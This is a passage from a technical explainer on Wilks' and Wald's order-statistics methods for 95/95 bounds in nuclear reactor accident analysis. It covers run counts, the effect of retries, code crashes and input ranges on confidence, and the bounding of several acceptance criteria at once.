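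Two older Korean studies had similar results. In *Monte Carlo Calculation for Uncertainty Quantification for LOFT L2-5 LBLOCA*, Chung simulated an experiment in a small test reactor, with 3,500 successful runs. The temperature distribution had two separate peaks because the cladding cooled briefly before the core refilled in some runs but not in others. First-order bounds again fluctuated as widely as the temperature itself. Second-order bounds were much steadier, though Chung still judged them insufficient. *Uncertainty Quantification of NEPTUN Analysis Using Wilks's Formula* covers 10,000 simulations of a test in which water refills a hot fuel bundle. It also found that first-order bounds were widely scattered, and it recommended second or third order.

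Kang, Lim and colleagues at the Korean nuclear safety institute made fresh samples for each bound instead of dividing up one long series (*Estimation of PCT95/95 for LBLOCA using Monte-Carlo and Wilks Method*, 2021). They assumed an APR1400 running at 10% above its normal power, varied 18 inputs, and used 5,000 runs as the reference. They then computed 30 bounds each at second, third and fourth order, which took another 11,100 runs. The average bound was above the reference at all three orders, and fourth-order bounds were the closest to it and the least scattered. Simulations of a loss-of-flow accident, in which the reactor keeps its water but the pumps stop driving it through the core, show the same trend.

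Kang and colleagues concluded that 1,000 runs, with the percentile estimated directly, would be better than any of these. But Wilks' method can also be used with 1,000 runs. The general formula then permits the 39th largest result as the limit, with an average coverage of 96.1%. Much of the weakness seen in these comparisons comes from small samples rather than from Wilks' method itself, and it shrinks as the order rises. Methods that are not based on ranks may still use the same runs more efficiently, but they require further assumptions.

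### Whether the extra runs are worth making

Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks’ Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, defend the first-order bound. They simulated an experiment in which water sprays cool a boiling-water reactor's fuel bundle, varying 31 inputs. They made 1,000 runs with uniform input distributions and another 1,000 with normal ones, then drew 1,000 subsamples from each set at each order. The first-order bound was high enough in 949 and 948 subsamples, the second-order bound in 955 and 958, and the third-order bound in 956 and 965. The first-order counts are just below 950, which is 95% of the subsamples, but chance alone would move them by about seven either way. The run counts keep the confidence near 95% at every order, so the slight rise with order does not mean that higher orders are safer.

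Mui and Kozlowski accept that higher orders locate the percentile more accurately, but argue that this brings no benefit in licensing, where an analyst needs the most extreme value to show that the model is conservative. That is right for a plant with plenty of margin, since a high bound that still passes does no harm. The argument is less convincing for a plant near the limit, because the standard requires only 95/95, and the third largest of 124 results meets it as fully as the largest of 59.

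Their results show how much the tail matters. With uniform inputs, the hottest of all 1,000 runs was only 38 °C above the 95th percentile, so no first-order bound from those runs could overshoot by more. With normal inputs, which allow rarer and more extreme values, the hottest run was 108 °C above it. An analyst usually does not know in advance which case applies. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, likewise disputes the impression that the method's simplicity makes it efficient and adequate.

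Extra runs take much less time than they used to. Lee and colleagues finished their 3,500 runs within two weeks on 14 ordinary PCs. At that rate 59 runs take about six hours and 124 take twelve, which is little extra time for raising a safe plant's chance of passing from 55% to 87%. Korean licensing methods already use the third largest result of 124 runs. For a code that takes days per run, or an analysis that has to be repeated for many break sizes, 59 may still be the practical choice. In either case the analyst has to fix the order before seeing any results, because someone who fails with 59 runs and then extends the sample to 93 has had two chances to pass.

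## What can invalidate the bound

The confidence in a 95/95 bound depends on the analyst drawing a fixed number of independent runs and taking the result of a fixed rank. Repeating the procedure until it gives a favorable answer, or dropping the runs that crashed, can reduce the confidence to much less than 95%, even if all the arithmetic is correct. Even with a faultless sample, the bound covers only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the inputs.

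### How much the bound varies

The bound is random, because a new set of runs would give a different largest value. In the lognormal experiment described earlier, the maxima of 1,000 samples ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, and 224 of them exceeded the first sample's maximum of 45. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, consider this a remarkable weakness. They ask whether the 95/95 standard is meant to allow this, and conclude that plants need a larger safety margin to compensate.

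They also show that the 224 higher values were not unusual. If an analyst draws one sample and then n more, the first maximum is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 maxima. The probability that at least k of the later maxima exceed it is therefore 1 − k/(n + 1), which is 78% for k = 224 and n = 1,000. On average, half of the later maxima are higher than the first. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* argues from repeatability, the requirement that a second analysis should give roughly the same limit as the first. In its repeat of the experiment with samples of 59, 234 maxima were above the first.

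The standard requires coverage, and the original experiment met that requirement, since 949 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded the true percentile. Wilks' derivation does not imply that the maximum is stable. A repetition gives a higher value half the time, but this is not a special defect of the method, because the same is true of any continuous quantity calculated from two independent samples of the same size, including the average of a million runs.

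The bound can vary widely between samples. Pál and Makai drew four samples of 100 from the same lognormal distribution, and their largest values were 33.25, 38.28, 35.88 and 53.05. If the acceptance limit were 40 and the analyst used the largest value as the bound, the plant would pass on three samples and fail on the other. The true probability of exceeding 40 is only 0.9%, so the failure would be a false alarm.

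Accident codes produce similar scatter. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) summarises an exercise in which up to 14 groups analysed the same large breaks, first in a test reactor and then in a closed US power station. A French group divided about 1,000 runs into samples of 59 and found a spread of about 150 K (270 °F) in the resulting bounds. A Russian group did the same with 999 runs of its own code, and the spread fell from 95 K with samples of 59 to 10 K with samples of 311, which allow a tenth-order bound. All 999 runs together gave a bound of 1,416 K, well below the acceptance limit of 1,477 K, but some first- and second-order bounds came close to the acceptance limit or exceeded it.

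Pál and Makai propose replacing the tolerance limit with a sign test, which counts the runs below the acceptance limit and also extends to several outputs. For a single output, this is the same as the Clopper-Pearson calculation. The count is random, so a second sample can still reverse the conclusion. Their table of acceptable counts uses a normal approximation, which makes it slightly too lenient. A plant passes with 108 of 110 runs below the limit, although the exact confidence is only 92%.

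A regulator can tolerate the scatter as long as chance alone decides which sample the analyst gets. A bound that is too high costs the plant's owner money, and the standard already allows a 5% risk that the bound is too low. That risk grows when the analyst can choose among samples.

### Trying again after a failure

Take a plant whose true exceedance probability is exactly 5%, so that it just fails to qualify. A test of 59 runs passes it with probability 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.85%. Now suppose the analyst responds to each failure by drawing 59 new runs, and gives up only after five samples. The plant fails only if all five samples fail, so its chance of passing is

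1 − (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>)<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.9515<sup>5</sup> = 22%

The submitted analysis would contain 59 clean runs and a claim of 95% confidence, but the procedure that produced it gives only 78% confidence.

Extending the failed sample does less damage, because the exceedances already found stay in the count. Suppose the analyst starts with 59 runs, fails, and continues to 93 in order to use the second largest result. The borderline plant passes at the first stage if none of the 59 runs exceeds the limit. It passes at the second stage if exactly one of the first 59 runs exceeds the limit and none of the next 34 does. Any of the 59 could be the one that exceeds it, and the other 92 must all stay below, so the total probability of passing is

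0.95<sup>59</sup> + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>92</sup> = 4.85% + 2.63% = 7.48%

Each test has an error rate of at most 5% on its own, but some samples that fail the first test pass the second, and these add to the total. A further extension to 124 runs and third order raises it to 9.3%. The same sums show what happens to a safe plant:

| Procedure | Chance of passing if the true exceedance probability is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
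|---|---|---|
| 59 runs, one attempt | 4.8% | 55% |
| 59 runs, up to two attempts | 9.5% | 80% |
| 59 runs, up to five attempts | 22.0% | 98% |
| 59 runs, extended to 93 after a failure | 7.5% | 79% |
| The same, then extended to 124 | 9.3% | 90% |
| 93 runs at second order, one attempt | 5.0% | 76% |

Retrying is tempting because, as the last column shows, an owner with a safe plant and an unlucky first sample would usually pass on a second attempt. But the regulator cannot tell this owner from one with a borderline plant, because both submit a passing sample.

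The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises that analysts may increase the number of runs from 59 to 150 or 200 when the tolerance limit approaches the acceptance limit. This is sensible when the analyst expects a small margin and chooses the larger number at the start. Adding runs after a disappointing first sample is the kind of extension shown in the table.

Analysts can allow for a second chance if they pay for it in advance. For example, they could make 70 runs and pass the plant if none exceeds the limit. If exactly one does, they continue to 100 and pass the plant if there are no more. The borderline plant then passes with probability

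0.95<sup>70</sup> + 70 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>99</sup> = 2.76% + 2.18% = 4.94%

This meets the standard, and the plant with a 1% exceedance probability passes 75% of the time, almost as often as with a fixed sample of 93 runs. Five separate attempts would also meet the standard if each had 90 runs instead of 59, but they could take 450 runs in total, which would be better used in a single high-order sample.

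### Fixing the seed and the run count

Retries are hard to detect from the finished analysis. The random inputs come from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that behaves like independent draws. The same seed always produces the same 59 sets of inputs, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation. But an analyst could try five seeds and submit only the one that passed, and repeating the calculation with that seed would not reveal the other four.

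The remedy is to fix the seed before the first run, preferably by having someone with no stake in the result choose it. The regulator could supply the seed, or the regulator and the analyst could agree on a rule for deriving it from public information. The analyst should also record the run count, the order, the input distributions, the code version and the treatment of crashed runs before the first run. A log of every run, including abandoned ones, then lets the reviewer check that the analyst followed the plan.

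A rerun is unavoidable if the analyst finds a mistake in the plant model after the first sample, because the old results are no longer usable. Keeping the old seed gives the corrected model the same draws, so any change in the bound comes from the correction and not from chance. Bias is still possible, because people look harder for mistakes after a failure than after a pass. A reviewer can reasonably ask whether the analyst would have found and corrected the same mistake if the first sample had passed.

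If engineers adjust the plant's design until it passes with one particular set of 59 inputs, they have fitted it to those inputs, and the final version needs a new sample with a new seed. Even with new samples, each unsafe version they test could pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does grows with the number tested. Developers who retest an AI system after a fix have the same problem.

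### Why the runs must be independent

Wilks' formula raises 0.95 to the power of the number of runs, which is correct only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* verifies the formula analytically and statistically and discusses how such assumptions may affect its use with computer codes. Inputs within a run may still depend on each other, and should if they do in the plant, as long as the analyst draws them from their joint distribution.

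Many engineers prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each input more evenly over its range. For 59 runs, it divides each input's distribution into 59 slices of equal probability, uses every slice exactly once, and combines the slices of different inputs at random. This makes the runs dependent, because no two runs can use the same slice of an input's distribution.

The dependence between runs can help. If the temperature depends on only one input and rises steadily with it, one of the 59 runs always falls in the hottest 1.7% of the distribution, so the largest result is always a valid bound.

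Latin hypercube sampling can also make the bound less reliable, as an example with two runs and two inputs shows. Suppose high temperatures occur when both inputs are in their upper halves or both are in their lower halves, which together make up 50% of cases. Two independent runs both miss these cases 25% of the time. Latin hypercube sampling makes the second run use the half of each input that the first run did not. If the first run has one input high and the other low, the second has the reverse and also misses, so both runs miss 50% of the time. With 59 runs and dozens of inputs, the effect may be much smaller, or the confidence may increase, but Wilks' formula no longer gives the confidence level. The analyst needs a new proof of it for the sampling scheme and the kind of code in question.

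Importance sampling draws more runs from the region that the analyst considers dangerous. The runs can still be independent, but they violate the method's requirement that they come from the distribution whose percentile the analyst wants to bound. If the analyst has guessed the dangerous region wrongly, the sample may contain fewer hot runs than a simple random sample would. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that both schemes may be inappropriate for tolerance limits and recommends simple random sampling. All the groups that applied Wilks' formula in its exercise used that method.

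### Runs that crash

Accident codes sometimes stop before the end of a simulation because the solution fails to converge. Ignoring these runs can invalidate the bound, since the conditions that make a code crash, such as cold water rushing into a very hot core, may also produce the highest temperatures. Replacing each failed run with a new random draw has the same effect as ignoring it. Neither does any harm if crashes are unrelated to temperature.

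Suppose the true exceedance probability is 5% and the code crashes only in half of the cases that would exceed the limit. Of every 1,000 runs, 25 crash and 25 of the other 975 exceed the limit, so the exceedance probability among completed runs is 2.6%. With 59 completed runs, the plant then passes about 22% of the time. This is the same as the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts with a code that never crashes.

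The safe approach is to assume that every crashed run would have given one of the highest results. Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*, apply it to a sample of 100 runs with four crashes. They had seen an approach that took the second largest of the 96 completed results as the bound, because a second-order bound needs only 93 runs. They reject this because the four missing runs may have been the hottest. In that case the second largest of the 100 results is missing, and the sample gives no 95/95 bound.

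If four runs crash, the analyst needs 181 runs in total, the sample size for a fifth-order bound. The analyst assumes that the crashed runs would have given the four highest results, so the largest of the 177 completed results ranks fifth and can serve as the bound. By the same reasoning, one crash requires 93 runs in total, two require 124 and three require 153. One Swiss group in the OECD exercise made 120 runs and had four crashes, so it was 61 runs short by this rule.

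The analyst also has to include this rule in the plan from the start. An analyst who makes 59 runs, sees one crash and then continues to 93 has extended the sample after what counts as a failure. In the worst case, where every exceedance causes a crash, the borderline plant again passes 7.5% of the time. Starting with 124 runs is safer because it allows for two crashes.

The analyst can often rescue a crashed run. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that most crashes in the plant calculations came from time steps that were too long while water was refilling the core, and a run that continues with shorter steps counts as complete. A crash well after the cladding temperature has peaked also does no harm, because the analyst needs only the peak. This was the case for most groups. The agency also gives a looser rule, which accepts a run if its values stayed within the range of the successful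 runs until the crash. This rule is not enough if the temperature was still rising, because nobody knows how high it would have gone.

If many runs crash, it is worth finding out which inputs cause the crashes. Hakimi, Brayer and colleagues (2024) treat this as a statistical problem in *Statistical Methods for the Study of Computer Experiment Failures*, using a code that simulates what happens when molten fuel meets water.

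### Uncertainty left out of the inputs

If the input distributions are too narrow, the results will be too close together, and Wilks' formula has no way to correct for this.

In the earlier example of normally distributed peak temperatures, the mean was 1,500 °F and the 95th percentile was 1,664 °F. An analyst who makes every input range half as wide as it should be will get about half the true spread, if the code's output varies roughly in proportion to its inputs. The largest of 59 runs then averages 1,616 °F and exceeds the true percentile in only 3% of samples instead of 95%. More runs increase the error, because the bound approaches 1,582 °F, the 95th percentile of the wrong distribution.

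The width of the input ranges usually matters more than the shape of the distributions. In the OECD exercise, the French group replaced its bell-shaped input distributions with flat ones over a somewhat narrower range, and its upper bound on the first temperature peak rose by 30 K. Cutting off the bell-shaped distributions at two standard deviations instead of about three lowered the bound by 15 K.

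Groups that analysed the same break in the same plant got upper limits for the peak cladding temperature that differed by as much as 221 K (about 400 °F), although the organisers had recommended common ranges for 20 of the inputs. Changing the number of runs moved a group's limit by no more than about 80 K. A Japanese group that varied only the 20 recommended inputs, none of which represented errors in the code's models, got an upper limit 53 K above its central calculation, while a Czech group that varied 44 inputs got one 239 K above. All the groups that used Wilks' method could claim 95/95 for their results, and a regulator cannot use the formula to decide which of them to believe.

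In the first half of the exercise, ten groups, nine of them using Wilks' method, simulated an experiment that had already taken place in a small test reactor. Eight of the ten calculated ranges that enclosed the measured cladding temperatures. Two failures in ten would prove little by themselves, but these groups already had the measurements, which nobody analysing a real plant would have. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the failures mainly to central calculations that were already far from the data and input ranges that were too narrow. Some groups had set their input ranges by expert judgement without enough experience of comparing the code with experiments. The agency therefore advises analysts to consider the central calculation and the input ranges before the number of runs.

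The 95% coverage is also easy to misread. Some inputs, such as the temperature of the emergency cooling water, vary from one accident to the next. Others, such as a coefficient for heat transfer from the cladding to steam, have a single true value that nobody knows exactly. Mendizábal Sanz calls these sources of uncertainty variability and ignorance, and random sampling treats them alike. If variability dominates, an exceedance probability of 5% means that about one accident in 20 would exceed the limit. If ignorance dominates, the 5% is closer to the chance that nearly every such accident would exceed it.

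### Differences between the code and the plant

Even if the input distributions were perfect, the code itself would still have errors. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true value of a safety quantity as the code's result plus a discrepancy. The 59 runs show how the code's result varies with its inputs, but they contain no information about the discrepancy.

Analysts try to include part of the code's error in the sample by treating its formulas as uncertain. For instance, they might multiply the calculated heat transfer by a random factor whose range comes from laboratory experiments. This accounts for errors that such a factor can represent, but not for a physical process that the code leaves out or a coarse division of the reactor into volumes. In one test in the OECD exercise, all the groups lowered the peak power of the fuel to the same value. The calculated temperature fell by 108 K in a German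 group's model and by 5 K in a Spanish group's, although both had divided the core in a similar way. Running either model 59 times would give a proper 95/95 bound on that model's results, but at least one of the two models must be badly wrong about the effect of fuel power.

Wilks' original problem did not have this gap between code and plant, because the sample consisted of real manufactured parts. Hessling stresses this difference and estimates that the usual bounds fail to cover the true result up to 10% of the time, instead of 5%. The 10% probably comes from multiplying the two 95s, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. If the true result behaved like one more run of the code, it would exceed the largest of 59 runs only once in 60 times. Otherwise, the number of runs does not limit the failure rate, which could be far above 10%.

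In *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems*, Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) mainly object that the usual methods assume simulated responses are identical to those of an actual reactor, when the data come from a different population, produced by an imperfect code with imperfect inputs. Sermer, Weaver and colleagues (2008) give the details in an earlier paper, *Using Statistical Inference for Decision Making in Best Estimate Analyses*. They argue that analysts should bound the true value by estimating the error of the calculation, and that a percentile of the simulated results is not equivalent to such a bound.

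Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calculation with the best available inputs gives 1,900 °F. The analyst then adds random errors to the inputs, and 90% of the new results lie between 30 °F below this value and 80 °F above it. The usual upper bound is the top of that range, 1,980 °F. Sermer and colleagues instead use the same results to estimate the error of a calculation with imperfect inputs. Such a calculation can easily be 80 °F too high but is unlikely to be more than 30 °F too low. The original 1,900 °F also came from imperfect inputs, so the true value is unlikely to be above 1,930 °F.

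In this case the usual bound is higher than it needs to be. If the errors were skewed the other way, from 80 °F below to 30 °F above, the usual bound would be 1,930 °F, which is too low because the reasoning from errors gives 1,980 °F. The two bounds agree only if the errors are symmetrical around zero. The errors are often asymmetrical when the safety quantity is itself a maximum, such as the highest power in any channel of the core, because taking a maximum tends to pick out the errors that push the result up. The 2014 paper reports substantial gains in margin over existing methods, both in theoretical problems and in problems that use reactor operating data.

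The objection is to what analysts choose to bound and does not affect Wilks' arithmetic. The 2008 paper even suggests using order statistics to estimate the percentiles of the error when the code is slow. Its approach also assumes that the code represents the physics well and that errors near the calculated state resemble those near the true one. If the code's physics is wrong, both bounds are wrong. A 95/95 result therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the code's runs with the chosen input distributions would stay below the bound. Engineers need experiments to check whether the plant would do the same, and they have to carry out most of these in test facilities much smaller than a power station.

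## Several acceptance criteria at once

The calculations so far bound only the peak cladding temperature. The US rule also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and limits the hydrogen produced by the reaction with steam to 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. Analysts usually calculate the hydrogen as core-wide oxidation. Each run gives all three quantities, so one sample can serve for all of them. Engineers have disagreed about whether that sample needs 59 runs or 124, but both numbers are correct because they support different claims.

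### Why separate bounds do not make a joint one

If two outputs are independent and each stays within its limit in 95% of runs, both do so in only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of runs. Almost one run in ten therefore violates at least one limit, although each output meets the 95% standard by itself. With three such outputs, all three stay within their limits in only 85.7% of runs.

When 5% of runs exceed each limit, the share that meets every limit depends on how much the violations overlap. If the same runs exceed the temperature and oxidation limits, 95% of runs meet both. If no run exceeds both, only 90% do. With three outputs and no overlap, the share is 85%. In a real accident the overlap should be large, because hotter cladding reacts faster with steam. It may not be complete, because oxidation builds up over time and a long, moderately hot period can cause more of it than a short, sharp peak.

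Mendizábal Sanz shows that a plant that meets all the criteria jointly at 95/95 also meets each one separately at 95/95, but the reverse is not always true. For example, a sample of 124 runs passes the test for a single limit if no more than two runs exceed it. If two runs exceed the temperature limit and two different runs exceed the oxidation limit, the plant passes both separate tests. But four of the 124 runs violate at least one limit, so the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of a violation is 7.2%. This is above the allowed 5%, so the plant fails the joint test.

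Confidence is also lower for two separate bounds together than for either one alone. The largest temperature from 59 runs falls below the true 95th percentile in 4.85% of samples, and so does the largest oxidation. If the outputs are independent, both bounds are high enough in 0.9515<sup>2</sup> = 90.5% of samples.

Even when both are high enough, each is only certain to cover 95% of its own output. The joint coverage, meaning the share of all possible runs that lie below both bounds at once, can still be less than 95%. For independent outputs it is the product of the two separate coverages, and with 59 runs this product reaches 95% with probability

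1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup> × (1 − 59 ln 0.95) = 80.5%

An analyst who presented two separate 95/95 bounds as a joint 95/95 bound would be wrong in almost a fifth of samples.

### Wald's procedure

Taking the largest value of each output does not give a fixed confidence. Pál and Makai point out that the probability of sufficient joint coverage then depends on the outputs' joint distribution, which nobody knows. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald found a procedure that avoids this problem.

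The analyst puts the outputs in an order, for instance temperature, local oxidation and hydrogen. The largest temperature in the sample becomes the bound on temperature, and the analyst removes the run that produced it. The largest local oxidation among the remaining runs becomes the bound on oxidation, and the analyst removes that run too. The largest hydrogen value among the rest becomes the bound on hydrogen.

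Removing the runs makes it possible to calculate the confidence. The highest temperature cuts off one of the n + 1 statistically equivalent blocks into which the sample divides the distribution. The other n − 1 runs all lie below that temperature and behave like a simple random sample from that part of the distribution. The largest oxidation among them therefore cuts off one more block, and so on. After d steps, the bounds exclude d blocks, as the d-th largest value of a single output would. The confidence therefore follows the formula for higher orders, with the number of outputs in place of the order, which gives the same run counts: 59 for one output, 93 for two, 124 for three and 153 for four.

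The same formula shows how much confidence the bounds lose if the analyst stops at 59 runs. Its terms for zero, one and two runs in the top 5% are 4.85%, 15.06% and 22.98%. Subtracting them one after another gives

- one output: 100% − 4.85% = 95.15%
- two outputs: 95.15% − 15.06% = 80.09%
- three outputs: 80.09% − 22.98% = 57.11%

With three outputs and 59 runs, the procedure gives joint bounds that cover less than 95% of the distribution in 43% of samples.

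Setting both a lower and an upper bound on every output leaves out twice as many blocks as setting an upper bound alone. This takes 93 runs for one output, 153 for two and 208 for three. Pál and Makai give 207 for three, which is one run too few because it gives a confidence of 94.93%.

The bounds depend on the order of the outputs. In this invented example, three runs stand out from a sample of 124, and all the others are lower on every output:

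| Run | Peak temperature | Local oxidation | Hydrogen, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,950 °F | 6.0% | 0.30% |
| B | 1,930 °F | 7.5% | 0.40% |
| C | 1,900 °F | 5.5% | 0.35% |

If the analyst starts with temperature, run A sets that bound at 1,950 °F. After run A is removed, run B sets the oxidation bound at 7.5%, and run C then sets the hydrogen bound at 0.35%. Starting with hydrogen gives 0.40% from run B, then 6.0% oxidation from run A, and finally 1,900 °F from run C. Both sets are valid 95/95 joint bounds, provided the analyst chose the order before seeing the results. If temperature is closest to its limit, putting it last makes sense.

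In the example, correlation between the outputs affects the bounds but not the confidence. When the same runs are extreme in every output, each removal also takes out a high value of the remaining outputs, so the later bounds are lower. If the runs ranked in the same order for all three outputs, the last bound would be the third largest value in the sample. When different runs are extreme in each output, the removals hardly affect the later outputs, and every bound is close to the largest value in the sample.

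An analyst can avoid choosing an order by reporting the largest value of every output, here 1,950 °F, 7.5% and 0.40%. No order gives higher bounds, so the joint confidence of these bounds is at least 95% with 124 runs, but the bounds are often higher than necessary. For temperature alone, the largest of 124 results has a confidence of 99.8%.

Korean analysts use 124 runs for a third-order bound, which is a tighter upper bound on one output, while Wald's method uses 124 runs to bound each of three outputs. In general, 124 runs are too few to use the third largest values of all three outputs as a joint bound. Doing so would leave out up to nine blocks, which requires 286 runs.

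### When a verdict against fixed limits is enough

If a regulator only wants to know whether the plant complies, the analyst can count a run as a failure when it exceeds any limit, instead of finding a bound for each output. Each run then has one result, pass or fail, however many criteria there are. If all 59 runs pass, the probability that a new run would violate at least one limit is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The same conclusion holds with one failure in 93 runs or two in 124.

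Pál and Makai's sign test for several outputs is so called because it records only whether the acceptance limit minus the result is positive or negative. It gives a Clopper-Pearson confidence limit on the probability of violating at least one criterion.

The joint test with 59 runs seems to contradict Wald's result. If the largest temperature, oxidation and hydrogen values from the 59 runs are all within their limits, then no run violated any limit, and the plant passes the test with 95% confidence. But by Wald's result, the confidence may be only 57% when the same three values are used as joint bounds.

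The two statements are compatible because the acceptance limits were set before the sample was drawn. However many criteria there are, a plant that violates at least one limit in 5% of runs has a 4.85% chance of producing 59 runs with no violation. The three largest values come from the sample and are as low as they can be without excluding any of its results. The region they enclose is smaller than the region within the acceptance limits, so it may leave out more than 5% of the distribution even when the acceptance limits do not.

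Extra criteria still make it harder for a plant to pass, even if the number of runs stays at 59. If a plant exceeds its temperature limit in 0.5% of runs, the probability that all 59 runs stay within it is 74%. With two more limits, each exceeded in a different 0.5% of runs, the probability that all 59 runs stay within all three limits falls to 41%.

Counting failed runs passes every sample that Wald's bounds pass. Suppose all three of Wald's bounds from 124 runs are within the limits. The run that set the temperature bound may still exceed the oxidation or hydrogen limit, because the analyst removed it before looking at those outputs. The run that set the oxidation bound may exceed the hydrogen limit for the same reason. No other run can exceed a limit, so at most two runs fail, which the count allows. The count also passes some samples that Wald's bounds reject, such as one whose only failures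 are two runs above the temperature limit.

The difference is largest for an analyst who makes 124 runs and requires the largest value of every output to be within its limit. A plant that violates some limit in 1% of runs passes this test only 29% of the time, compared with 87% if the analyst instead counts the violating runs among the same 124.

### Using the largest ratio

Mendizábal Sanz describes a way to get somewhat more than a pass/fail result from 59 runs. For each run, the analyst divides every output by its acceptance limit and keeps the largest ratio. In the example above, run A has ratios of 0.886 for temperature, 0.35 for oxidation and 0.30 for hydrogen, so its result is 0.886. Each run then has one number instead of three, so the ordinary first-order formula applies. If the largest result across the 59 runs is below 1, every run met every limit.

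The largest ratio also bounds each output, but only in proportion to its limit. If it were 0.886 in a sample of 59, the analyst could state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs stay below 88.6% of every limit at once. This gives a useful temperature bound of 1,950 °F, but the oxidation bound would be 15.1%, twice the highest value in the example. The oxidation bound would also depend on the temperature scale. In kelvin, 1,950 °F is 90.6% of the limit, which would raise the oxidation bound to 15.4% without changing the verdict.

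The divisors can be the acceptance limits or any other values known independently of the sample, such as the results of one run with every input at its central value. Mendizábal Sanz notes that using other values can make the bounds much more efficient, but only if the ratios vary over similar ranges. Suppose the central run gave 1,600 °F, 3% oxidation and 0.15% hydrogen. Run B's hydrogen value is 2.67 times the central one, and multiplying the central temperature by that ratio gives a useless bound of about 4,270 °F. The hydrogen ratio would determine all three bounds, because hydrogen varies far more relative to its central value than temperature does.

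The method also works for a single quantity that varies over time. A code calculates the cladding temperature at many successive times, and the temperature at each time can count as a separate output. The largest ratio over all these outputs gives a band that encloses at least 95% of the temperature curves over their whole length. This still takes only 59 runs, although the band may be very wide. Wald's procedure would need at least one run for every time step, and in practice many more.

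### Proving each criterion at a raised level

Wald's procedure and the joint count both require each run to produce every output. This may be impossible if different teams calculate the outputs with different codes. The analyst can then show separately that each criterion is met, but must do so at a higher level than 95/95.

With two criteria, the analyst divides the permitted 5% equally. Each criterion has to hold in at least 97.5% of runs, so that at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5% of runs violate one or the other. The confidence has to rise in the same way, because each of the two bounds may be wrong. The run count for 97.5% coverage with 97.5% confidence is

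n ≥ ln 0.025 / ln 0.975 = 145.7

which rounds up to 146. For three criteria, each level rises to 98.33% and the count to 244. Ten criteria take 1,058. If the criteria come from separate calculations, each needs its own sample, so the total is 292 runs for two and 732 for three.

These counts allow for the worst case, in which violations of different limits never coincide. Mendizábal Sanz gives slightly lower levels for criteria that are checked independently, but this only reduces the runs per criterion from 146 to 144 for two criteria and from 244 to 239 for three. If all the outputs come from the same runs, this approach uses more runs than necessary to get a joint result.

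The table compares the routes for a joint 95/95 result:

| Route | Runs for two outputs | Runs for three outputs | What the analyst can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's procedure | 93 | 124 | An upper bound on every output |
| Counting runs that exceed any limit | 59 | 59 | A verdict, and a bound on the probability of a violation |
| Largest ratio of result to limit | 59 | 59 | A verdict, and one percentage that applies to every limit |
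| Each criterion at a raised level | 146 for each | 244 for each | An upper bound on every output, even from separate calculations |

Bounds on every output are useful for more than deciding whether the plant meets the acceptance criteria. They show the owner how much margin each quantity leaves for a change to the plant, and they stay valid if a regulator later tightens one of the limits. An analyst who needs this information has a good reason to make the extra runs.

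### The dispute over 59 and 124

Guba, Makai and Pál brought Wald's procedure into reactor safety in 2003, in a paper on the statistics of best-estimate methods. In related work, Pál and Makai call a system safe only if the probability that all its outputs are within their limits together is near 1. They argue that testing dependent outputs separately can lead to false decisions about safety, and they recommend either the sign test or Wald's tolerance region.

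Two artificial samples, each with 100 pairs of values from normal distributions, illustrate the sign test. In the first, the correlation between the two outputs is 0.1, and four pairs violate a limit, two for each output. Separate tests show with 95% confidence that each output complies in at least 93.8% of cases, but the joint test shows that both comply together in only at least 91.1%. In the second sample, the correlation is 0.7, and two pairs violate a limit, one of them on both outputs. The separate figures are 95.3% and 93.8%, and the joint figure is also 93.8%. An analyst who looked only at the better output would approve this second system at 95/95, although the joint test rejects it.

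Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, read the regulations differently, assuming that they set an individual criterion for each output, so that each bound has to cover 95% of its own output. They call this "bracketing" and contrast it with the traditional "coverage" approach, in which the bounds must together enclose 95% of all possible results. In bracketing, the confidence is the probability that every bound covers at least 95% of its own output, regardless of how many runs violate at least one limit.

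Nutt and Wallis show that correlation between outputs matters under both definitions, and they check their formulas against simulations. For joint coverage of two outputs, they identify three limiting cases. If the outputs are so strongly correlated that the same runs are extreme in both, the confidence is the same as for one output. If the outputs are independent, an expression due to Wilks gives the confidence. If no run can be extreme in both, Wald's result gives it.

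The effect is easy to calculate for a sample of 59 runs in which the analyst takes the largest value of each output as its bound:

| Relation between the outputs | Each of two bounds covers 95% of its own output | Two bounds jointly cover 95% | Each of three bounds covers 95% of its own output | Three bounds jointly cover 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same runs are extreme in all | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
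| Independent | 90.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 58.3% |
| No run is extreme in more than one | 90.5% | 80.1% | 86.0% | 57.1% |

Under the bracketing definition, 59 runs still give less than 95% confidence unless the correlation is nearly perfect, but the shortfall is much smaller and takes fewer extra runs to correct. With two outputs, 72 runs are enough to keep each bound's probability of failure to at most 2.5%. With three, it takes 80 runs to keep each probability to at most 1.67%. These counts are sufficient for any correlation, because the probability that at least one bound fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Someone who accepts Nutt and Wallis's reading of the rule and wants 95% confidence in all three bounds at once therefore needs 80 runs, rather than 59 or 124.

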